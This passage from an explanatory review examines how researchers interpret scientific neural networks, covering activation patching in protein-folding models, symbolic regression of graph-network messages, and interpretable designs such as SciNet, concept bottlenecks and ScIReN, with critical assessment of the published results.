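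In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied how these models predict one of two common shapes, a helix or a hairpin (in which the chain doubles back on itself). They copied activations from a protein with one shape into the matching region of a protein with the other. Copying both the sequence and pair representations at every block changed the predicted shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. For the successful cases, they then copied one representation at one block at a time. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the sequence representation worked only in early blocks, and copying the pair representation worked mainly in later ones.

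This suggests that information moves from the sequence representation to the pair representation early on, and Lu and colleagues tested that by blocking the route between them. When they copied the other protein's sequence representation into ESMFold's first block, the pair representation came to resemble that protein's within about ten blocks, but not if they blocked the route during those blocks. Blocking the route over a 15-block window that began in the first few blocks almost eliminated hairpins, while blocking it from the twelfth block or so onwards had no effect.

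Lu and colleagues also identified some of the information that passes along the route. Attraction between opposite electric charges can hold the two sides of a hairpin together. They found a direction for charge in the sequence representation and used it to represent the two halves of a helical region as oppositely charged, without changing the amino acids. In early blocks, this produced hairpins in all three models. Giving both sides of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart. In late blocks, a linear probe could predict the distance between two amino acids from the pair representation with an R² of about 0.9, and reducing that distance in the activations also produced hairpins.

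The model first passes chemical properties such as charge to the pair representation, then turns them into distances, and then calculates the coordinates. This is closer to a decomposition than a list of features is, because interventions support both the quantities and their order. The steps are less clearly separated in Boltz-1, where the first takes place mostly in a separate module before the main blocks, and copying the pair representation works almost throughout. The 40% success rate also leaves many cases unexplained. The order is that of the model's calculation, which may differ from the order in which a real protein folds.

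In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a circuit of named features in ESMFold. They trained sparse autoencoders at five blocks, had a language model name the features, and used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature depends on earlier ones. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of the resulting links. One link connects a feature for the amino acid glycine to a feature for contacts involving glycine. Another connects glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which makes no chemical sense because only cysteine forms them.

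A link without chemical support might reveal a shortcut in the model, or it might come from a misnamed feature. The supported links need care too, because some of the explanations are loose, such as that acidic amino acids tend to be exposed and exposed ones tend to pair. To interpret the 73%, a biologist would want to know how many links between randomly chosen features would seem equally reasonable. Interventions provide a more objective check. Removing a feature changed the linked later feature 1.42 times as much as a matched control change did, a real but modest effect.

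### Terms of a nuclear mass formula

In the studies of the spring and the radar, the researchers chose the candidate methods first. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, looked for structure first and then compared it with theory. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons Z and neutrons N. The most important property is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have estimated it since the 1930s with the semi-empirical mass formula:

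E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

where A = Z + N. The terms represent the nucleus's volume, its surface, the electric repulsion between protons, the imbalance between protons and neutrons, and the extra stability that comes from pairing.

The network receives each number only as a label, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. After training, its internal representations of the numbers lay in order along a helix, with even and odd numbers separated. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix to these points and changed its shape. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, as the volume term might. Widening it made the energy fall off more steeply away from the most stable nuclei, which resembles the effect of the imbalance term.

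They also examined the last hidden layer, which is the most natural one to compare with the formula because the output is a weighted sum of its activations. They split the activations into principal components and compared each component's values with each term of the formula across all nuclei. One component looked like the volume term and another like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that matches no term in the formula but closely resembles a correction from the nuclear shell model. In that model, nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are especially stable.

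The matches vary in strength. The volume and surface terms are so similar that a component resembling one will resemble the other. If A is spread evenly from zero upwards, the cosine similarity between A and A^(2/3) is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Principal components are also uncorrelated by construction, so they couldn't represent these two terms separately even if the network did. The staircase is better evidence because few other quantities would produce it. But Kitouni and colleagues compared many components with many terms and judged the best matches partly by eye. Apart from the changes to the helix, they didn't intervene to check that the network uses the matched components as the theory would. Their claim to have fully described the network's algorithm is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

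They then applied symbolic regression to the features of the last hidden layer. The resulting formula predicted binding energies more accurately than the semi-empirical one, though it was harder to interpret. Symbolic regression applied directly to the binding energies did worse, which suggests that the network had divided the problem into parts that are easier to write as equations.

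## Replacing parts of a trained network with equations

Kitouni and colleagues used symbolic regression to summarise a network's last hidden layer. Researchers can go further by replacing part of the network with the formula that describes it, then checking how well the hybrid model predicts.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression only adjusts the constants in an equation of fixed form, such as melt = a · T + b, while symbolic regression also searches for the form itself. *Interpretable Neural PDE Solvers using Symbolic Frameworks* (Lee, 2023) traces the method to John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, which improves programs or formulas by a process similar to natural selection.

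The search treats each formula as an *expression tree*. In the tree for melt = 4 × (T − 1), the multiplication is at the top, with 4 and the subtraction below it, and T and 1 are below the subtraction. This tree has five nodes, and the number of nodes is the usual measure of a formula's complexity.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how PySR, an open-source program, searches for formulas. PySR starts with several populations of formulas. It repeatedly compares a few formulas chosen at random, copies one of the fitter ones and alters the copy. It might turn a minus into a plus, delete a node or swap a branch with another formula. Every so often it simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations.

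Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, so PySR returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity. To pick one from this list, it calculates

score = ln(previous error / new error) / added complexity

where "previous" refers to the next simpler formula on the list. If two extra nodes halve the error, the score is 0.35. If they reduce it by only 2%, the score is 0.01, and the extra nodes are probably fitting noise.

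### One interaction instead of a whole system

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. A formula for the gravitational pull of one body on another needs roughly 16 symbols, and ten distinct symbols can form 10¹⁶ strings of that length. The acceleration of one body among six is a sum of five such pulls, so its formula has more than 80 symbols, and the number of possible strings exceeds 10⁸⁰.

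Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried this direct approach on a simulated six-body system, using the program Eureqa. Eureqa's formula for the acceleration of body 2 fitted the data very poorly. It contained coordinates of bodies 1, 4 and 6 but not the position of body 2.

They had more success when they first trained a graph network to predict the accelerations. The network works in three stages:

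message from body j to body i: eᵢⱼ = φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

sum of messages: ēᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

acceleration: aᵢ = φᵥ(vᵢ, ēᵢ)

Here v lists a body's position, velocity, mass and charge, and φₑ and φᵥ are small neural networks. Every pair of bodies shares the same φₑ, so the search only has to find a formula for how two bodies interact. The search can also handle the two functions one at a time. If each function required testing a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would require testing 10¹⁸ combinations, but searching for them separately would require testing only two billion formulas.

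Each message has 100 components, far more than a force needs in two or three dimensions. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the messages:

loss = mean |a − predicted a| + 0.01 · mean |e|

A component that barely improves the predictions now adds more to the training loss than it removes, so training pushes it towards zero. After training, they kept the components that varied most, two or three depending on the number of dimensions. They recorded the largest one for 5,000 pairs of bodies and searched for a formula that reproduced it from the masses, charges and relative positions. The last step is to put the formulas back into the network and refit their constants to the data.

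### Why messages are mixtures of forces

Training rewards accurate accelerations and never specifies that a message should be a force. But suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and ignore mass for the moment. When a body has only one neighbour, φᵥ has to turn that neighbour's message into its force f:

φᵥ(e₁) = f₁ and φᵥ(e₂) = f₂

When both neighbours are present, the network adds their messages, while in nature their forces add:

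φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so φᵥ multiplies the summed message by a matrix. If messages have as many components as forces, this matrix has an inverse, and each message is that inverse times the true force. The messages therefore contain the forces, but each message component may combine several force components.

In a two-dimensional example, springs with a natural length of 1 pull with a force of 2(r − 1) at length r. A body at the origin has one neighbour at (3, 4), which is 5 away and pulls with a force of 8, and another at (0, 2), which pulls with a force of 2. The network might use fₓ + f_y as one message component and fₓ − f_y as the other.

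| | Force | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour at (3, 4) | (4.8, 6.4) | (11.2, −1.6) |
| Neighbour at (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4.8, 8.4) | (13.2, −3.6) |

φᵥ can calculate the correct total force from the summed message: (13.2 − 3.6)/2 = 4.8 and (13.2 + 3.6)/2 = 8.4. Messages containing the squares of the forces would not work, because the squares of 6.4 and 2 add up to 44.96, whose square root is 6.7 instead of 8.4.

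For a network trained on such springs, Cranmer and colleagues found the formula

e₁ = 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy give the neighbour's relative position. This is very close to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the same as 0.30fₓ + 0.68f_y. For the neighbour at (3, 4), both come to about 5.8. The factor (1 − 1/r) is the physics, since it makes the force vanish at the natural length. The numbers 0.30 and 0.68 are specific to this network, and another training run could produce a different mixture.

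Mass adds a further ambiguity because φᵥ also receives the mass of the body it updates. The messages can carry either forces, which φᵥ divides by the mass, or accelerations, which need no division. Tan and colleagues found that their formulas for two of the force laws did not include the receiving body's mass, so those messages were accelerations.

### Which networks contain a readable law

Cranmer and colleagues checked how well a linear mixture of the true forces reproduced the main message components. These are the R² values for two-dimensional systems:

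| Force | 100 components, no penalty | 2 components | 100 components, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/r | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/r² | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Electric charges | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

They also tested three-dimensional versions, for a total of eight systems. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law in all eight when the messages had exactly as many components as the force, in six with the penalty, and in none without either restriction.

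The networks' predictions were about equally accurate in all three designs, with errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045 for the springs and 49, 50 and 52 for the charges. Accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whether a network contains a readable law. The derivation suggests that an accurate network can lack one because, with 100 components, the matrix in φᵥ has no inverse. It can therefore cancel most of what the messages contain, and this may include the largest components.

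Even when the messages contain the forces, the search has to choose between several formulas. For the 1/r² force in two dimensions, the correct form is a mixture of m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³, where m₂ is the neighbour's mass. The table gives some of the formulas the search returned, with scores calculated from the published errors.

| Complexity | Formula | Mean error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 914 | 0.25 |
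| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69 | 0.32 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula with a complexity of 12 ranks first by a small margin, although it leaves out Δx and has nearly nine times the error of the formula with a complexity of 20. A physicist would probably prefer the longer formula and delete the stray 6.07, but only because the answer is already known. The choice of search program can also affect the result. For a three-dimensional spring, Cranmer and colleagues list a failure with Eureqa, which returned a formula that didn't depend on distance, and a success with PySR.

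### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict the overdensity δ at each halo, which is how far the density there exceeds the average. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. After training with the penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. The search produced

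δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass, d is the distance between two halos and the C's are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the mass within a fixed radius. A second formula, which used the halos' speeds instead of their masses, had an error of 0.120.

Cranmer and colleagues explain that closer halos have more influence, but the exponent C₇ is 20.3, so the formula acts almost like a distance cutoff. A neighbour 10% closer than the distance at which the weight falls to half has 89% of the full weight, while one 10% further away has 13%. The new formula is therefore more similar to the hand-designed one than it looks. The cutoff may partly result from the researchers smoothing the density before calculating δ.

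They also repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos. The search returned a formula of the same form, and they compared it with the network on the halos they had left out:

| | Average error, δ up to 1 (used in training) | Average error, δ above 1 (left out) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network within the training range but much more accurate outside it. With only seven constants, it couldn't fit the finer details of the training data, and some of those details evidently didn't hold in denser regions.

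### Gravity from the Solar System

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained on 30 years of positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons system and validated on another three years.

Lemos and colleagues built more physics into the network. One neural network calculates a three-dimensional force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. The forces on the two bodies in a pair are equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. For each body, the model adds up the forces and divides by a learned number for that body, which acts as its mass in Newton's second law. Lemos and colleagues fixed this number at 1 for the Sun to set the scale. Because the model uses a fixed division instead of a learned function φᵥ, it cannot undo a mixture of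 force components, so the linear ambiguity disappears.

PySR then searched for a formula that fit 500 examples of the learned force, and the best formula it found was Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues refitted the masses using this formula, and the new masses matched the known values almost perfectly. Simulated orbits were also far more accurate with the formula than with the network. The refit probably helped because a flexible force function can compensate for a wrong mass, which Newton's law can't do.

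The result is impressive, but it relied on a lot of prior knowledge of mechanics built into the model. The network mainly had to learn how the force depends on distance and the two masses. Newton's law had also already shaped the training data, because NASA calculates the Horizons orbits by fitting gravitational models to observations. Without the built-in structure, a network can learn piecemeal rules instead, as the transformer trained on planetary orbits did.

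### Pruning the messages

In February 2026, Tan and colleagues released SymTorch, a software package that can apply this procedure to any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. It records the component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR, and replaces the component with the chosen formula. The rest of the network can then continue training.

They also introduced a new way to shorten the messages. Instead of penalising large components, they periodically measure how much each component varies over 10,240 examples and switch off those that vary least. This pruning ends about two thirds of the way through training. They tested it on charges, springs, and 1/r and 1/r² forces in two dimensions, with two message components per system:

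| Type of network | Message components with the correct form, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 components, no restriction | 4 |
| 2 components from the start | 8 |
| Penalty on message size | 6 |
| Pruning | 8 |

Tan and colleagues say the advantage of pruning is that it doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions in advance. But they also describe reducing the messages until their size matches the system's number of dimensions, which seems to require knowing that number.

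The count is also generous because it includes incomplete and inaccurate formulas. For the springs, both formulas from the unrestricted network contain only Δy, so nobody could reconstruct the horizontal force from them. For the charges, one of the pruned network's formulas has a factor of 1/(r + 0.036) where the true law has 1/r. The added 0.036 weakens the force by less than 4% at a distance of 1 but by 27% at 0.1, and charges interact most strongly at short distances.

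### Formulas for a single solution

A formula can be extremely accurate without being a law. In *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) trained graph networks on simulated waves and flows, sampled on a coarse grid with up to 10% added noise. They fitted separate formulas to the message function and to the function that updates each grid point. The update function also received the point's coordinates and the time.

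For a wave with 0.2% noise, the search returned

u = sin(3.1416x) · sin(3.1416y) · cos(3.1416t)

with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. This is the exact standing wave in the data, with π correct to four decimal places. But the wave equation holds for waves of every shape, and this formula holds for only one. Without any noise the error was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than a million times larger, so the outcome seems to depend a good deal on luck in the search.

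Another test used a pattern of vortices that fades without changing shape, its velocity multiplied by 0.99005 at each time step. With 0.1% noise, the formula multiplied the velocity by 0.99006 and added a small contribution from the messages. Chen and colleagues consider this evidence that the method captures the laws of conservation and dissipation in a fluid. But any pattern that faded at this rate would give nearly the same formula, which has no terms for pressure or for the flow carrying itself along. Without noise, the update formula for this flow didn't include the messages at all, so it can't show how the network uses neighbouring points.

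The result for a drifting, spreading bump is closer to a law. In the correct equation, the rate of change depends on the slopes in x and y, weighted 1 to 0.5, plus a small diffusion term. With 0.5% noise, the resulting formula had weights of 1 to 0.51, but it left out diffusion and added an incorrect growth term.

The method does tolerate noise well, whereas an older one, PDE-Net 2.0, broke down on the wave at 0.2% noise. A formula for one solution can also be what someone wants. Tan and colleagues fitted a formula to an entire physics-informed network for heat flow and got sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t), where the true solution is sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t). Such a network represents a single solution and has only two inputs, so nobody has to split it into components first.

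### Materials and molecules

In *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (November 2026), Yao, Reuter and Xu replaced all the learned functions in a graph network instead of just one or two. They first used a program to search for a suitable design, including the number of layers and whether each layer takes the sum, average, minimum or maximum over neighbouring atoms. After training the best design, they fitted a formula to every output of every layer, in most versions adding a linear correction, and refitted all the constants together. They then removed terms until a short formula remained.

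They applied this to the band gap of a solar-cell material, the energy released when molecules dissolve in water, and the binding energy of molecules on metal surfaces. The table gives root-mean-square errors, with the number of fitted terms in brackets. Errors for the long versions were measured on test data, and the others on the whole dataset.

| Property | All layers replaced, long version | Short formula | Symbolic regression without a network |
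|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap (eV) | 0.005 (304) | 0.016 | – |
| Dissolving in water (kcal/mol) | 1.16 (220) | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Binding to metal (eV) | 0.27 (801) | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For binding to metal, the original network had a cross-validation error of 0.19 eV. The long formula's error is fairly close to that, but with 801 terms it is hardly more readable than a network. On the whole dataset, shortening the formula raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66 eV, almost as high as for symbolic regression on simple averages of the atomic features. An intermediate formula with 30 components had an error of about 0.47 eV.

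The short band-gap formula is the most convincing of the three because its two components are easy to understand. The program averages the inverse length of the lead–iodine bonds around each atom and takes the minimum over all atoms. It also averages how closely the bonds around each atom align with the vertical axis and takes the maximum. Earlier studies had connected bond lengths and angles to the band gap. A materials scientist could test the formula by straining the crystal so that only these extreme values change.

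The binding formula is less convincing, even in the case that Yao and colleagues present as a success. For a molecule attached to rhodium at three points, it predicts −0.90 eV, close to the reference value of −0.97 eV. But its two components contribute −0.40 and +0.39 eV, which nearly cancel. The constant term alone, which uses no information about the molecule or the surface, gives almost the same prediction, −0.89 eV.

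Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas can't contain anything the network can't express. Their network designs combine information from connected atoms, so an effect that depends on explicit angles between bonds, or on atoms far apart, may not appear in any formula, even if it is important in nature. Automating the search for a design reduces guesswork, but someone still has to decide which designs the search includes.

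### Errors that compound

The clearest measurements of the effect of replacing several parts with formulas come from a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tan and colleagues compressed the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers, fitted formulas relating the two, and replaced up to ten of the 28 layers. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It was 10.8 before any replacement.

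| Layers replaced | Rise in perplexity | Sum of the rises when replacing each layer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 4.9 |

The fourfold difference is too large to come from the two columns' different samples of text. Tan and colleagues fitted each formula separately, using activations from the intact model. Once a formula replaces an early layer, the later formulas receive inputs unlike those used to fit them, and their errors add to those from the earlier formulas. Compression causes much of the damage, but a bad formula can cause far more. In one early layer, compression alone raised perplexity by about 5, while compression with a formula raised it by nearly 2,000.

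Refitting all the constants together, as Yao and colleagues do, should reduce this problem. Tan and colleagues tried a related remedy on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. They mixed its three variables into ten artificial measurements. A linear map compressed these to three numbers, and a small network calculated how fast those numbers change. Replacing the small network with formulas raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7, and retraining the linear map around the formulas lowered it to 12.7. All three errors are tiny compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. The formulas look nothing like the Lorenz equations because the three numbers are arbitrary mixtures of the original variables, much like the messages in a graph network. Other methods avoid the separate fitting stage by building the search for equations into an autoencoder.

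### The network's formula or nature's

Those errors were for the trajectory used in training. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas were substantially more accurate than the network they had replaced. The dark-matter formula and Newton's law also outperformed the networks they came from. This is ideal for discovering a law, but it is a reason for caution when using the formulas to understand the networks, because a formula that is more accurate than a network can't describe it exactly.

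The dark-matter errors give a minimum for the disagreement between the formula and the network. Outside the training range, the network was wrong by 0.142 on average and the formula by 0.089, so their predictions must have differed by at least 0.053 on average, and probably by more. The formula does not show how the network fails in dense regions, which is what a user of the network would most need to know.

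Refitting an equation after extracting it widens the gap between the equation and the network. Cranmer and colleagues refitted their constants to the data after the search, and Lemos and colleagues refitted the masses. Both steps improve the law but remove traces of what the network had learned. Searching for short formulas has a similar effect, since it tends to discard the network's irregularities along with the noise.

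A hydrologist who wants to know how the river network represents snowmelt should therefore fit the formula to the network's own outputs, leave the fitted constants unchanged, and measure how closely the formula matches the network. The most informative cases are the network's errors. If the network wrongly predicts a flood after a warm January has already melted the snow, a faithful formula must predict the same flood.

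Tan and colleagues encountered this distinction when they asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to add pairs of three-digit numbers and searched for a formula that reproduced its answers. The candidates included x₀ + x₁, but the scoring rule selected a longer formula with several small extra terms. The longer formula is wrong as arithmetic, but it could describe the model better, provided the extra terms predict the model's mistakes on sums not used in the search.

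## Building models out of physical steps

A formula fitted to a finished network usually gives different results from the network in some cases, often the ones that matter most. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for science in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*. They say that attribution methods only approximate the network and can mislead, whereas the steps of an interpretable model are the actual computation that produces its output.

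The usual worry is that such a model will be less accurate. *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning* (Soelistyo and Lowe, 2024) replies that many different models may fit the same data about equally well, and that some of these should be simple. A second worry is that if designers fix the steps in advance, they only get back what they already believed. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) points out that physical theories grew out of earlier theories and may not be the simplest way to describe the data. In that paper, the network therefore learns its own quantities, and only their number is restricted.

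### A narrow layer

Iten and colleagues modelled their network, SciNet, on a physicist who condenses an experiment into a few numbers and then answers questions from those numbers alone:

observation → encoder → a few hidden numbers → decoder (which also receives a question) → answer

In one test, the observation consisted of 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum over five seconds, and the question was a time of up to ten seconds. Only the stiffness κ and the damping b varied between pendulums. The hidden layer had three neurons, one more than the problem needs.

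For each hidden neuron, the encoder returns a mean μ and a spread σ, and the network adds random noise of size σ to the mean before passing it to the decoder. Training minimises

loss = (answer − correct answer)² + (β/2) · Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. A neuron that carries no information can stay at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where its term takes its lowest value, 1. A neuron that passes on a value with noise of only 0.1 has a term of at least 4.6. Training therefore uses a neuron only if it improves the answers enough to justify the cost.

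After training, SciNet predicted positions with an error below 2% of the pendulum's starting amplitude. One hidden neuron depended almost linearly on b, another almost linearly on κ, and the third was nearly constant. A physicist would have chosen the same two quantities. But the decoder is still an ordinary network, so nobody can read off the operations that turn κ, b and a time into a position.

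The clean separation also depends on the data, in which Iten and colleagues sampled κ and b independently. If stiff pendulums had always been heavily damped, one neuron could have represented both.

In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. Iten and colleagues allowed the hidden numbers to change only by a constant amount each week. The direction of Mars from Earth can't follow this rule, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The directions of Earth and Mars from the Sun can, because on the simulation's circular orbits Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. SciNet switched to these Sun-centred angles, but it stored mixtures of the two. Any fixed mixture also advances by a constant amount, so training didn't favour the pure angles. The result is striking, though it depended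 heavily on the constant-step rule, which the designers chose.

### From a video frame to an equation of motion

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) extends SciNet so that it also learns the equations its hidden numbers obey. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, had already combined the two tasks in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. One of their inputs was a simulated video of a swinging pendulum. In suitable units, the pendulum's angle z obeys

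z̈ = −sin z

where each dot stands for a rate of change with time, so that ż is the speed and z̈ the acceleration. The network received only images. Its narrow layer had one neuron, whose acceleration had to equal a weighted sum of terms from a fixed library. Gao and Kutz (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants*, who repeated the experiment, list twelve terms: a constant, the powers and products of z and ż up to the third order, sin z and sin ż. The correct answer has a weight of −1 for sin z and zero for everything else.

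The loss has four parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ₁ |ẍ − ẍ*|² + λ₂ |z̈ − z̈*|² + λ₃ Σ |ξ|

Here x is the video frame and x̂ its reconstruction. The library equation gives the acceleration z̈*, and ẍ* is what this implies for the pixels. The ξ's are the weights of the library terms. Without the pixel term, the network could make the error in z̈ arbitrarily small by shrinking z. The last part pushes the weights towards zero, and every 500 passes through the data the program permanently deletes those smaller than 0.1.

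Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians. A correctly trained model can then produce a later frame as follows:

| Step | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Frame and its rate of change | Neural network | Angle 0.524, speed 0 |
| Apply the law | Angle | −sin z | Acceleration −0.5 |
| Move forward 0.2 time units | Angle, speed, acceleration | Numerical integration | Angle 0.514, speed −0.1 |
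| Decode | New angle | Neural network | New frame |

The rate of change is necessary because a single image doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving. The two middle steps are ordinary mechanics. The first and last steps are still opaque, but they only translate between pictures and angles, and anyone can check them with a protractor.

Champion and colleagues recovered the correct equation in five of ten training runs. Gao and Kutz changed the method for choosing which terms to keep during training, and 12 of their 15 runs succeeded.

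Gao and Kutz also filmed a real swinging rod for 14 seconds. All ten runs with the new method returned a sine law, z̈ = −16.06 sin z, from which they derive a gravitational acceleration of 9.876 m/s², very close to the true 9.81. This figure deserves little weight, because the rod was 1.23 metres long and 16.06 × 1.23 is 19.8, twice the published value. Halving 19.8 would be right for a point mass halfway down the rod, but for a uniform rod swinging from its end, the same equation gives 13.2. The equation also left 96% of the variance in the hidden variable's acceleration unexplained. To compare the hidden variable with angles measured by hand, Gao and Kutz rescaled it, on the grounds that the units of an angle are arbitrary, but −sin z describes a pendulum only if z is in radians.

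### Named concepts

Scientists who already know which quantities matter can put them into the network by name. In a *concept bottleneck*, the network first predicts a list of concepts and then calculates its answer from that list alone:

input → concepts → prediction

loss = prediction error + λ · (sum of the concept errors)

Training needs a correct label for every concept as well as for the final answer. A river model might have the concepts "snow on the mountain" and "saturated soil". If the snow value were wrong, a hydrologist could correct it by hand and recalculate the flow.

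In this design, a concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. Suppose snow is labelled only yes or no, but the flow depends on the amount of snow. The first part of the network could return 0.90 for 100 millimetres of snow and 0.95 for 300. Both round to yes, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second part can recover the amount from the second decimal. A hydrologist who then changes "no" to "yes" by entering 1 unknowingly specifies a very large snowpack.

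Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 and checking whether the forecasts get worse would expose this. Training the second part on the true labels would prevent it, but the forecast would then have no information about the amount of snow. It would be better here to replace the yes/no concept with the amount of water in millimetres, which the flow depends on.

### Classifying a cell with a short formula

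Soelistyo and Lowe built a similar layer without concept labels. Their task was to classify cells in microscope images as being in metaphase, when chromosomes line up before division, or interphase, the long period between divisions. They kept a tenth of their 8,021 labelled images for testing.

An autoencoder trained on about 2.1 million unlabelled images first reduces each picture to 32 numbers. Its loss penalises statistical dependence between these numbers, which encourages each to describe a separate aspect of the picture. Soelistyo and Lowe varied the numbers one at a time and looked at the decoded images. Two numbers changed the size of the central cell's chromatin (its DNA and the attached proteins), and two changed how elongated it was. They then trained a small classifier while removing most of its connections. In all ten runs, it kept exactly these four numbers and dropped those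 describing neighbouring cells. Finally, symbolic regression on the four produced

score = z₂₉ · (z₁₇² + z₂₁²) − exp(exp(z₃))

A score of zero or more means metaphase. z₁₇ and z₂₁ measure elongation in different directions, and the sum of their squares stays the same however the cell is turned. With z₂₉ = 1, z₁₇ = 2, z₂₁ = 1 and z₃ = 0, the score is 5 − 2.7 = 2.3, so the cell is in metaphase. Raising z₃ to 1, which means larger chromatin, lowers the score to about −10 and changes the answer to interphase. A perfectly round cell always counts as interphase. This agrees with the known biology, since metaphase chromosomes form a compact, narrow band.

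| Model | Test accuracy | Size of the classifier (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network throughout | 99.7% | 9,697 |
| Autoencoder and dense classifier | 99.0% | 8,641 |
| Autoencoder and sparse classifier | 97.0% | 180 |
| Autoencoder and formula | 97.4% | 17 |

Soelistyo and Lowe stress that the formula keeps about 98% of the accuracy, but it makes nearly nine times as many mistakes as the ordinary network, roughly 21 in 800 images instead of 2. The reported model sizes exclude the encoder. The encoder is a convolutional network in every case, so the step from image to size and elongation is no more readable than before. Size also appears in two variables, and it isn't clear how they differ.

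Some of the lost accuracy may not matter to a biologist. Soelistyo and Lowe could reverse the dense classifier's answer by changing only the neighbouring cells, which by definition have nothing to do with the central cell's stage. They suggest that cells about to divide have grown and pushed their neighbours away, so an empty neighbourhood is a useful clue. Training a dense classifier on the four central variables alone could show how much accuracy this shortcut provides.

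### Known equations with unknown parameters

Earth scientists often have equations they trust but don't know the parameters, which vary from place to place. ScIReN, Fan and colleagues' model, learns the parameters and leaves the equations alone:

local conditions → encoder → parameters → limits → process model → prediction

The encoder is a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network*. In its simplest form, it calculates each parameter by adding up one curve per input:

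p = b + φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …

A scientist can plot every φ and see, for example, how temperature affects a decay rate. A second layer of curves allows the inputs to interact. The next stage keeps each parameter within a plausible range. Fan and colleagues use a straight line with flat ends for this, because the usual S-shaped function would bend a relationship that is really straight. The process model then calculates the output, and the error passes back through its equations to adjust the curves. The full loss is

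loss = prediction error + penalties for (parameters out of range + large curves + many inputs + rough curves)

with a separate weight for each penalty.

Their simpler example is the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem releases through respiration:

R = R_b · Q^((T − 15)/10)

where T is the air temperature, R_b is the base rate at 15 °C and Q is the factor by which respiration grows when the air warms by 10 °C. R_b depends on conditions in a way the model has to learn, while Q is a single learned constant.

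This equation shows how two parameters can compensate for each other. Suppose the true values are R_b = 2 and Q = 1.5, but the model has settled on Q = 2:

| Temperature | True respiration | Wrong R_b that hides the error | Model's respiration |
|---|---|---|---|
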